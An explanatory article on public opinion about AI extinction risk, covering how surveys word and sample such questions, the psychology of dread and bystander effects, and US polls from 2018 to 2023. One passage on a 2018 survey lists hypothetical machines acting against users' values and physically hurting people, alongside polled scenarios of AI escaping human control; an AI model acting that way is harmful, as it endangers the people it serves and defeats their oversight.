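# Public opinion on AI risk: who expects catastrophe, who expects business as usual, and why

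## The two expectations and how surveys measure them

Public opinion on AI risk is what people believe and feel about the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) could do, from lost jobs and faked videos to human extinction. Survey researchers ask about extinction too. That risk drew much more attention in May 2023, when many of the best-known people in the field signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

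Survey answers reflect two broad expectations. The catastrophe view is that advanced AI may well cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A person can hold this view and still think survival more likely than not. The continuity view, also called business as usual, is that AI will change life as electricity, cars and the internet did. It will create new industries, ruin some trades and cause a fair number of accidents, but people will survive and stay in charge.

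### Between the two views

Most positions lie somewhere between these ends, partly because how much AI changes society and whether humanity survives are separate questions. An accountant might expect software to take over her whole profession within ten years, and also expect the government to retrain or pension off everyone who loses work. She expects upheaval but not catastrophe. Her brother might think there is a 4% chance that AI kills everyone this century and still consistently pay into his pension, because he thinks AI very probably won't kill him before he can draw it. Ordinary behaviour is therefore only weak evidence that someone doesn't believe in the small risk they report, though it is stronger evidence when the reported risk is large and near.

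Specialists' estimates of the risk span almost the full possible range. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, at effectively zero. Researchers also use other labels for similar positions. In that paper, "AI risk skepticism" covers both doubt about the proposed routes to disaster and the belief that the danger is unfounded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* uses "concerned" for one side in a group of 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI risk over the next hundred years.

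### Five kinds of question

A headline such as "Most people fear AI will end humanity" could be based on any of five different survey questions: how likely people say the event is in words, what numerical probability they give it, how much they worry about it, how high they rank it, and which laws they would support. Suppose a bus driver takes a survey that includes all five.

A survey asks the driver how likely it is that AI will one day cause human extinction, and he can answer "very likely", "somewhat likely", "not very likely" or "not at all likely". He picks "somewhat likely". This shows that he doesn't dismiss the idea, but not much more, because people attach very different odds to the same words. Friedman's *Value of precision* describes a misunderstanding of this kind that had serious consequences. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately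 put the plan's chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean that the odds were good. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 people, in which readers kept closer to a standard scale of meanings when they saw numbers, alone or next to the words, than when they saw words alone.

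Likelihood ratings also don't measure how bad respondents think an event would be. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports a survey in which US voters and AI experts rated 18 scenarios separately for likelihood and impact. Respondents rated the existential scenarios low on likelihood and high on impact.

A numerical question, such as "What is the percent chance, from 0 to 100, that AI causes human extinction by 2100?", avoids the trouble with words because there is no "yes" to interpret. The driver answers 5%. Researchers can compare his figure with other people's only if everybody had the same event and deadline in mind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, gave each participant one of three versions of the question. The first version was about future AI advances causing human extinction "or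 similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". The second counted only cases caused by a human inability to control advanced AI, and the third added a 100-year limit to the first. The second and third events are both included in the first, so a consistent person can't give either of them a higher probability.

People who agree about the risk can give very different answers if surveys ask them about different time periods. A 10% risk over a hundred years, spread evenly, is about 1% over the next ten. Many respondents also can't give a number. When the polling firm YouGov tested how people read probabilities, about 37% answered "don't know", compared with roughly 20% in an ordinary survey on current affairs.

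Asked "How worried are you, if at all, that AI could cause human extinction?", the driver says "very worried". That is consistent with his 5% estimate, since plenty of parents would worry about a 5% chance of losing a child. The question measures a feeling, and feelings about a hazard depend on more than its odds. They also depend, for instance, on dread, the sense that the hazard is deadly and beyond control, or on the affect heuristic, the habit of judging risk and benefit from one overall feeling. Pollsters often ask the looser question "How worried are you about AI?", and a person may answer "very" while thinking only of fraud or a daughter's job prospects.

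Questions about priority measure how an issue ranks against others. Someone who worries that AI could cause extinction may still name rent as the issue that matters most in deciding how to vote, and that answer doesn't show that he thinks AI is harmless. The result also depends heavily on whether the pollster supplies a list. *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide from the American research organisation Pew Research Center, describes a test after the 2008 presidential election. When interviewers read out five issues, 58% of respondents chose the economy. When respondents had to name an issue themselves, 35% named the economy, and 43% gave an answer that was not on the other group's list. An issue that few people bring up unaided may therefore do well when it is listed.

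A survey question can use the word "priority" without measuring how people rank AI risk against other concerns. For example, a pollster could adapt the 2023 Statement on AI Risk and ask, "Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war?" A respondent can say yes without ranking any other concern lower.

Finally, surveys measure support for a policy, with questions such as "Would you support or oppose a law that halts work on the most powerful AI systems until independent experts judge them safe?" The driver supports this law. His neighbour might too, although she thinks talk of extinction is silly, because of what AI is doing to her trade. A "yes" shows approval of the measure as described, for whatever reason, and the description often leaves out the drawbacks. Pew's guide gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans favoured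 military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. A comparable addition to the AI question would be "even if this meant that another country built such systems first". YouGov has warned of the opposite fault, where the pollster gives a reason for only one side and so leads people towards it.

### Where "p(doom)" came from

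P(doom) is the nickname for a person's answer to the numerical question: their stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something about as bad and as permanent. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and in the rationalist community, a loose circle of people interested in sound reasoning, many of whom write on the web forum LessWrong. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use it, in a 2009 comment on that forum. It spread much further in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and the prominent researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of AI's dangers.

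The nickname leaves out details needed to compare such numbers. People differ over which outcomes count as doom, what the deadline is, and whether to assume that AI more capable than humans gets built at all. Someone who gives doom a 20% chance if such systems arrive, and gives their arrival a 50% chance, could sincerely report either 20% or 10%.

### Who answers the survey

Suppose 1,000 people take the driver's survey and 40% of them are worried about extinction. How well that figure represents the whole country depends first on how the pollster found those people.

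In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. American pollsters commonly draw home addresses at random from a postal list and invite the residents to join a panel, a standing group that answers surveys online. This falls slightly short of the definition, because the pollster knows each address's chance of selection but not the chance that a resident will agree to join. An opt-in panel has no random draw. Its members join through advertisements, through websites that pay for completed surveys, or on their own initiative.

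Both kinds of pollster then weight the answers, counting some people as more than one person and others as less so that the sample resembles the population. If 60% of the thousand are graduates in a country where 35% of adults are, each graduate counts as 0.58 of a person (35 divided by 60) and everyone else as about 1.63. If 30% of the graduates and half of the others are worried, the raw result is 38% and the weighted result is 43%. Weighting corrects only the imbalances that the pollster knows about. If people who enjoy new technology are more likely to join online panels, whatever their education, weighting by education will not correct that error.

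Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* measures how much this matters in practice. In 2021 Pew gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 American adults, drawn from three probability panels and three opt-in sources, and weighted all six samples the same way. It then compared the results with 28 facts known from government data. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8.

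Much of the error in the opt-in samples seemed to come from people who say "yes" to almost anything. On average, 8% of adults in those samples, and 15% of those under 30, answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. Such respondents distort estimates of rare beliefs the most. If 5% of a country holds some view and 8% of the sample says "yes" to everything, the survey will show nearly 13% holding it.

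Opt-in samples aren't always worse than probability panels. In the same study, they came closer to the true turnout in the 2020 election, which the probability panels overstated by 8 or 9 points. *The Accuracy of Measurements* quotes a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which concluded that samples without a random draw have often done well in election polling but that the evidence for them on other subjects is less clear. Election polls can also be checked against the result, while there is no official count of how many people fear extinction.

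The margin of error is the range within which chance alone could plausibly have moved a result. For a simple random sample, at the customary 95% level of confidence, it is

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of people who gave the answer and n is the number who took part. With 40% of 1,000 people, p × (1 − p) is 0.24. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00024, the square root of that is about 0.0155, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.030, or 3 percentage points. The pollster would report 40%, plus or minus 3. If she repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh samples, about 95 in every 100 of the ranges she got this way would contain the true share.

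The margin of error is larger for small groups. For a hundred respondents under 25, for example, it would be nearly 10 points. It is also larger for a change between two surveys than for either survey alone. With 1,000 people in each survey, the margin for the change is about 4.3 points, so a rise from 40% to 43% could easily be due to chance.

The margin-of-error formula accounts only for chance differences in who gets sampled. Opt-in panels aren't randomly sampled, so a margin reported with their results assumes that the volunteers, once weighted, behave like a random sample. Increasing the sample from 1,000 people to 100,000 also doesn't correct the error caused by a badly worded question.

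### How the wording moves the answer

Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Hill and Roberts measured it in *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* by randomly showing people either a claim, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", or its denial. Without the bias, the share of people who accept the claim would equal the share who reject the denial.

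Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) reanalysed those data in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* and put the gap at about 15 percentage points. When they repeated the experiment in August 2025, the gap was 12 points on the same low-cost platform and 5 on a better panel. Oddly, the effect on the low-cost platform was strongest among people who claimed a postgraduate degree, a pattern that disappeared on the better panel. The researchers attributed this pattern to careless and fraudulent respondents, whom attention checks did not fully screen out.

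So more people will probably endorse the statement "AI will probably wipe out humanity" when asked whether they agree or disagree with it than when asked to choose between it and "Humanity will probably survive AI". Cruz and colleagues recommend offering a choice between opposing statements in most cases.

The answer options also affect the results. In January 2002, according to Pew's guide, 34% of Americans wanted President Bush to focus on foreign policy and 52% on domestic policy. When the survey offered "the war on terrorism" instead of "foreign policy", the figures were almost exactly reversed. Listing "AI escaping human control" instead of "new technology" should produce a similar jump. Earlier questions can change answers too. In a December 2008 test, 88% of people who had just rated the president said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with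 78% of those who hadn't. A question about extinction is likewise likely to get different answers after ten questions about the dangers of AI than at the start of a survey.

When people type in a probability, such as their p(doom), suspiciously many type 50. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found this excess of 50s even for fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, but it disappeared when people marked their answer on a printed scale. People seem to type 50 because "fifty-fifty" is an everyday phrase for "I don't know". When Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2011), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked people to explain their answers, those who had said 50% were more likely than others to choose "no one can know the chances" or to admit that they had no idea.

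The same two researchers later tested a remedy on 5,366 Dutch adults in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (2018). Some typed a number and others clicked on a line from 0% to 100%. With all answers rounded to whole numbers, 0, 50 and 100 made up 32% of the typed answers and 15% of the clicked ones. The clicked answers also matched people's health and habits at least as well as the typed ones, so the line did not simply add noise.

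A few such answers can badly distort the mean. If 80 out of 100 people sincerely say 5% and the other 20 say 50% to mean that they have no idea, the mean is 14%, almost three times what the people with an actual estimate believe. The median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, is still 5%.

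## The psychology of extreme risks, and whether it carries over to AI

Writers on AI risk often explain public opinion using psychological studies that predate the technology, mostly on subjects like nuclear power, food preservatives or smoke in a waiting room. Some of these studies suggest that people will fear AI too much, and others that they will fear it too little.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

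In the 1970s the American public was far more afraid of nuclear power than most engineers were, and the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues wanted to know why. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report asking members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a community club and a group of risk experts to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Each person gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item with a score of 200 was judged twenty times as risky as the lowest one.

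The experts' scores closely followed the number of people each item kills a year, while the other groups' scores followed it only moderately. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first, partly because they had a very bad year in mind. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous. The main study of reactor safety at the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths.

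The same people then rated every item on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, and whether they can think about it calmly or feel dread. Many of these ratings overlapped. If mountain climbing scores high on both "voluntary" and "controllable", nuclear power scores low on both, and the other 28 items follow the same pattern, the second scale adds little to the first. The researchers averaged each group's ratings, calculated how closely each pair of characteristics correlated across the 30 items, and ran a factor analysis. This method replaces many overlapping scales with a few that hold most of the same information. Two factors were enough to summarize the nine characteristics, and they looked the same in all four groups.

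Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) made the two factors famous, using a longer list of 81 hazards and 18 characteristics. The first factor is dread, which combines the feeling of dread with a lack of control, deadly consequences, the potential for catastrophe, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The second is unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk". It covers hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to show their harm. Dread mattered more to people's judgments. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier people thought the hazard was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

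In the 1979 study, dread, lethality and people's own estimates of deaths together predicted the risk scores of the League members and the students almost perfectly. The fit is suspiciously close, perhaps partly because "I dread it" and "it is very risky" mean nearly the same thing to most people. Because the ratings are averages, they help explain why nuclear power frightens the public more than X-rays do, but not why it frightens one person and not another. That may depend on such things as trust in government or beliefs about the end of the world.

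### One feeling behind two judgements

Risk and benefit tend to go together in the real world, because people ban or abandon things that are both dangerous and useless. But in surveys, the more useful people think something is, the safer they tend to think it is. The affect heuristic would explain this, since people would be basing both judgements on "affect", the sense of goodness or badness that comes with an idea, often instantly. In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) invite readers to notice what they feel when they read the word "treasure".

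Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested this in two ways. They first asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and pesticides. They gave half the students only about five seconds per rating, because people in a hurry should rely more on feeling. The average correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 in the hurried group and −0.12 in the other. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 in the hurried group and 0.07 in the other.

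In the second experiment, 213 American students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student read only about high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. One text, for instance, was about how nuclear power reduces dependence on imported oil, and didn't mention safety. For all three technologies, students who read only about high benefits then rated the risks lower. Likewise, students who read only that nuclear power had a good safety record raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02 out of 10.

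Results varied a lot around these averages. The text shifted the intended rating in only half of the cases. In that half, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% and moved the wrong way 23%.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about high benefits lowered judged risk by 0.62 points on the ten-point scale, and reading about high risks lowered judged benefit by 1.01. Reading about low benefits did not raise judged risk, although the affect heuristic predicts that it should.

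Neither team showed that feelings cause the link. Someone who reads that nuclear power supplies much of the country's electricity might reason that the authorities wouldn't rely on it if it were very dangerous, and so lower their estimate of the risk without being influenced by feelings.

### The smoke-filled room

Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students at Columbia University fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room while smoke came in through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When a student sat with two confederates of the experimenters, who glanced at the smoke and went on writing, only 10% did. When three real participants sat together, somebody reported it in 38% of the groups. If each of the three had been as likely to report it as a student sitting alone, somebody would have done so in 98%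 of the groups (1 − 0.25³).

FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter in an open textbook, gives the researchers' two explanations: diffusion of responsibility, in which each person leaves it to the others to act, and social inhibition, in which other people's passivity makes a person unsure and slow to act. Diffusion of responsibility fits a stranger's accident better than it fits the smoke-filled room, where the students who stayed were breathing the smoke themselves. Many of them said afterwards that they had taken it for steam or air-conditioning fumes. Apparently each had seen the others looking calm and concluded that nothing was wrong, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

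The samples were small, with 24 students sitting alone, ten sitting with confederates, and eight groups of three. The effect also seems to depend on how unclear the danger is. *The unresponsive bystander* (Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues, 2006) pointed out that earlier researchers had mostly staged harmless emergencies. When Fischer's team staged a more dangerous one, people with company were about as likely to help as people on their own.

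So the smoke-filled room is a fair model for AI only while the danger looks ambiguous and people misjudge each other. Pluralistic ignorance requires that many people are privately worried and that they underestimate how worried everyone else is. A poll that finds widespread private worry establishes only the first condition. A survey could check the second by asking "How worried are you?" and then "What percentage of people in this country would you say are worried?"

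### Habit and large numbers

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, asked people to imagine that they had inherited money and had to choose between several investments. Some participants were told that most of the money was already in one of them. Participants chose each investment more often when it was the existing one. This doesn't show that people expect things to stay as they are. Someone could expect AI to transform the world and still vote against measures that would change their own routine.

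People's reactions also grow much more slowly than the number of victims. Desvousges and colleagues surveyed people on how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

Something similar happens with human lives. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh et al., 1997) asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were. Respondents were judging the proportion saved, and a life in the larger group counted for less than a tenth as much as one in the smaller group.

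### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

Human extinction is the largest number of victims there could be, and it also ends the possibility of future generations. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied whether people give that second loss any weight, using samples from Britain and the United States that came to 2,507 people in all. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which has three outcomes:

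1. There is no catastrophe.
2. A catastrophe kills 80% of the world's population.
3. A catastrophe kills everyone.

Researchers asked participants to consider three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people agree that the third is the worst, so the question was whether the difference is greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Parfit, whose version had 99% dead instead of 80%, thought the difference between the second and third was much greater, because extinction also destroys everything humanity might have become. Only about 23% of participants agreed when asked the plain version of the question.

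That share roughly doubled, to about 44%, when the victims were zebras, and to about 47% when the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. More people also chose the last step when they read about the long-term consequences, and about three-quarters did when they also read that the survivors would go on to build a far better world than today's. The researchers concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering and don't think about the distant future until something prompts them to.

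The majority's answer is defensible. If only the people now alive matter, the first step is worse because it kills four times as many of them, and philosophers still disagree about how much weight to give people who may never exist. Most participants also thought humanity should try to prevent extinction. For surveys about AI, the result suggests that the word "extinction" may add little to respondents' worry when a question already mentions billions of deaths.

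### Yudkowsky's two arguments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, brought much of this psychology into the debate. In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), he argued that people are bad at thinking about the end of humanity. They judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic), and nobody can remember an extinction. For example, people on flood plains often fail to buy even subsidised flood insurance, and they tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst one possible. He also discussed insensitivity to large numbers, the affect heuristic (judging risks by how they feel) and people's tendency to be less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

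His list also includes errors that could lead people to exaggerate a danger. One is the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed story seems more probable than a vague one, although adding details can only make a story less probable. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave a higher figure.

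Yudkowsky's second argument is about timing. He had already retold the smoke experiment in *Bystander Apathy*, and in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) he applied it to AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He argued that people who see smoke already know there may be a fire, so the main purpose of a fire alarm is to make it socially safe to react. Once it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He predicted that no such signal would come for AI, and that respectable people would go on calling the danger remote until very late.

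The 2023 Statement on AI Risk seems to have been aimed at a similar problem, since its introduction listed creating "common knowledge" of experts' concern among its goals. But people don't always need an alarm. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992 because of scientific reports and years of argument, without any single event that made concern acceptable overnight.

### Which way each mechanism points

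Applied to AI, these mechanisms make different predictions, and several of them could work in either direction.

| Mechanism | Prediction | How it would work for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dread | Alarm | A loss of control would be deadly, worldwide and involuntary |
| Unfamiliarity | Alarm, fading with use | New systems that few people understand seem risky until they become routine |
| Availability | Calm, until a memorable disaster | Nobody can recall an AI catastrophe |
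| Pluralistic ignorance | Calm | Worried people see colleagues carrying on as usual |
| Insensitivity to numbers | Calm | Eight billion deaths feel little worse than a million |
| Affect heuristic | Both | People who like AI judge it safe, and people who dislike it judge it dangerous |
| Status quo bias | Both | People resist whichever they see as the change: AI itself, or a halt to its development |
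| Conjunction fallacy | Both | A detailed story seems likelier, whether it ends in a takeover or in a cure for cancer |

There are so many psychological explanations to choose from that anyone can explain away an opinion they dislike. A worried woman can say that her calm brother is copying the people around him, and he can reply that she has watched too many films about killer robots. Both could be right about the psychology, but neither would have learned whether AI is dangerous. Yudkowsky warned of this in 2008, advising anyone who suspects another person of a psychological error to first show where that person has the facts wrong.

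There was no fire even in the smoke-filled room, so the students who stayed in their seats were right that they were in no danger. An experiment can show bias without settling who is right only if people's answers change in response to something that should make no difference. The confederates' calm comes close to meeting that condition, although other people's reactions are often useful evidence. A clearer case is a text about oil imports that makes people judge a reactor less dangerous.

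### What researchers have tested on AI itself

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues applied Slovic's style of rating to AI in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025). They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 statements about AI in ten years' time, judging how likely each one was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

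On average, the experts thought the 71 developments more likely, more useful and less risky than the public did, but they thought the catastrophic ones less likely. Both groups leaned towards "will not happen" for AI that "destroys humanity", the experts much more firmly, with an average of −76 against the public's −20. For AI that humans can no longer control, the public leaned towards "will happen", at +18, while the experts were at −24. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so their averages for single statements are rough.

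The inverse link between risk and benefit that the affect heuristic predicts also appeared for AI. People who saw AI as riskier tended to see it as less useful, though the correlation was weaker among the experts (−0.30) than among the public (−0.64). When Brauner and colleagues used both ratings to predict how positive people felt about AI, benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the public and about three times as much for the experts.

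The design may have produced some of that correlation. Because each person saw a different 15 statements, someone who drew a grim set would report high risk and low benefit whatever their general feeling about AI. Members of the public also answered quickly, typically taking 9.8 minutes to give 75 ratings and answer other questions. That leaves less than eight seconds per rating, not much more than Finucane and colleagues allowed their hurried students. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that they captured quick emotional reactions more than considered opinions. But the experts answered just as fast, so haste alone doesn't explain why the link was weaker among them.

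Members of the public rated their personal risk from AI destroying humanity at 42 on average, well below the 67 for AI supervising people's private lives. Hardly anyone can believe that surveillance would harm them more than extinction would, so respondents probably factored likelihood into their ratings and gave lower scores to outcomes they doubted. The American survey of 18 scenarios avoided this problem by asking about likelihood and impact separately.

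Brauner and colleagues didn't measure dread or what respondents thought other people believed, so their data can't be used to test Slovic's two factors or pluralistic ignorance. A correlation also can't show whether people think AI is safe because they like it or like it because they think it's safe. To find out, researchers have to vary what people read about AI and see which answers change, as experiments with warnings have done since 2023.

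## 2018 to 2023: the first surveys on AI and human extinction

In June 2018 YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI for two Oxford researchers, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. It was one of the first large surveys to include human extinction among the possible answers. YouGov drew a random target sample from the population, then chose members of its opt-in panel who matched it on key demographic traits. Because panel members had volunteered, they may still have differed from the public in ways the matching didn't cover.

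### What Americans expected in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported that 41% of respondents supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. They then asked about much more powerful machines, which the Center for the Governance of AI chapter *High-level machine intelligence* defines as able to do almost every task that is economically important today better than the median human. They asked respondents to suppose that such machines could exist one day and to say how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be.

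About 12% chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction, and 22% chose "on balance bad". Another 21% chose "on balance good", and 5% chose "extremely good". The rest were neutral or didn't know.

The 12% who chose "extremely bad" may include people who expected a disaster short of extinction, because the answer covers both. This share also can't be compared directly with the 9% from a 2016 survey of AI researchers, which was the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome. If every researcher had answered exactly 9%, probably none would have picked "extremely bad" as the outcome they expected.

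The public also expected these machines soon. The median respondent gave them a 54% chance of arriving by 2028, while the researchers had given them a 50% chance by 2061. The researchers' definition was stricter, requiring machines to beat all humans at all tasks, but Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained such a large gap.

Earlier in the questionnaire, each person had rated the likelihood within ten years and the impact of five of 15 global risks, such as extreme weather and cyber attacks. A global risk meant an event that could seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Harmful consequences of AI ranked near the bottom on both scales, close to synthetic biology. Weapons of mass destruction had the highest impact rating, and respondents gave their use an average chance of 49%.

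These probabilities are too high to take literally, because together they imply that about eight of the 15 disasters would happen within the decade. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that people had stayed near the middle of the scale, where the option was 40% to 60%. The order of the risks is probably more informative than the probabilities themselves.

Zhang and Dafoe offered two explanations for why people who feared "extremely bad" machines put AI so low on the list. The average American may not have seen AI as a serious global danger at all, or people may have feared it in the long run but not within ten years. The second explanation fits the answers about high-level machines only if people expected the harm to come some years after the machines did, since many thought the machines themselves would arrive within ten years.

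A third possibility is that respondents never connected the two questions. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls updated until January 2024, contains an even sharper contrast. In 2017 the polling firm Morning Consult found that 50% of Americans agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, and 31% disagreed. A year later, Zhang and Dafoe's respondents put AI around last out of 15. AI Impacts concluded that at least some people say AI will have enormous consequences when a question prompts them to think about it, but that this doesn't affect their answers to other questions.

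Zhang and Dafoe (2019) found a similar pattern in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* when respondents rated the importance of 13 problems that governments and companies might have to manage. One was an accident with AI in weapons or vital infrastructure that kills at least 10% of all humans. Another was machines that unintentionally act against their users' values, for instance by physically hurting people. Respondents rated the first problem as less important than the second. The researchers interpreted this as people marking the first problem down because they thought it unlikely, much as the Germans in Brauner and colleagues' later study seem to have done when they rated their personal risk from extinction. Surveillance, fake content, cyber attacks and data privacy ranked highest. All four were in the news, and Facebook's chief executive had testified to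 Congress about a leak of users' data two months before the survey.

### What people pictured before chatbots

Most of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents thought that virtual assistants, driverless cars and social robots used AI, and most thought that Google Translate and Facebook's photo tagging did not. They had been using AI for years without calling it that, so their answers about "AI" partly reflected their views of robots.

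*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, deliberately left AI undefined and asked people to write down the feelings or emotions that the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought up.

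About 23% of the answers expressed worry and 19% excitement, and some expressed both. Another 24% were about the future or science fiction, such as robots, aliens or the Terminator. One Australian wrote that AI might be the start of something amazing or "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)". Worry appeared in 30% of American answers but only 9% of Indian ones, although the online panels in Brazil, India and Nigeria were younger and more urban than those countries' populations. The worry category was too broad to measure fear of extinction, since it included people who disliked being tracked or expected to lose their jobs.

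Films were a major source of these ideas. Among respondents who had heard of AI, 40% said they had learned about it from films or television shows in the past year, and 13% from using a product that contained it. Kelley and colleagues also cite a 2016 American poll in which only 19% of people had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal tested eight common stories about AI on the British public for their 2019 study *Scary Robots*. According to Kelley and colleagues, the great majority of those stories caused more concern than excitement.

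Still, in 2019 most people in the eight countries hadn't decided whether AI would turn out well or badly. The most common view, at 41%, was that it would be good or bad for society "depending on what happens". Only about 1% thought it wouldn't have much effect, so even people who expected business as usual generally expected considerable change.

### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the end of January 2023, 60% of Americans had heard of it or similar systems, according to a Monmouth University telephone poll. In the same poll, 55% were worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015. Monmouth hadn't asked the question in between, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to ChatGPT.

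In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some advanced AI development. More than a thousand technology leaders and researchers signed it. Within about two weeks, YouGov polled 20,810 Americans. According to AI Impacts, 46% were concerned that AI would end the human race and 40% were not, while 69% supported a pause and 13% opposed it.

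The 69% who supported the pause had just read an argument for it. When YouGov tried other wordings the following week, support was around 60%. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then told people that some technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed, and found 51% in support and 25% against. The wording changed support by up to 18 points, but supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every version.

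On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, more than a hundred professors of AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics replied that talk of extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing. Some also suspected the companies of exaggerating the power of their products.

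Three pollsters soon asked Americans whether they agreed with the sentence. YouGov found that 55% agreed and 18% disagreed, while Rethink Priorities found that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more caution in AI development, polled 1,001 voters through YouGov in July and found that 70% agreed and 11% disagreed.

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 76% were at least "somewhat concerned" about AI as a threat to the existence of the human race, compared with 46% in YouGov's April poll. Part of this gap probably comes from the answer options. YouGov offered "very", "somewhat", "not very" and "not at all" concerned, while the AI Policy Institute offered "extremely", "very", "somewhat" and "not at all". A mildly sceptical voter who would have told YouGov "not very concerned" had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all" in the AI Policy Institute's poll,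 and many probably chose "somewhat". The samples also differed, and the Statement came out between the two polls, so the scale may not account for the whole gap.

The same applies to the institute's most striking result, that 86% thought it at least "somewhat likely" that AI could accidentally cause "a catastrophic event". Someone who pictured an explosion at a chemical plant could have given that answer. Of the seven risks on the institute's list, voters were most concerned about hackers using AI to steal their personal data.

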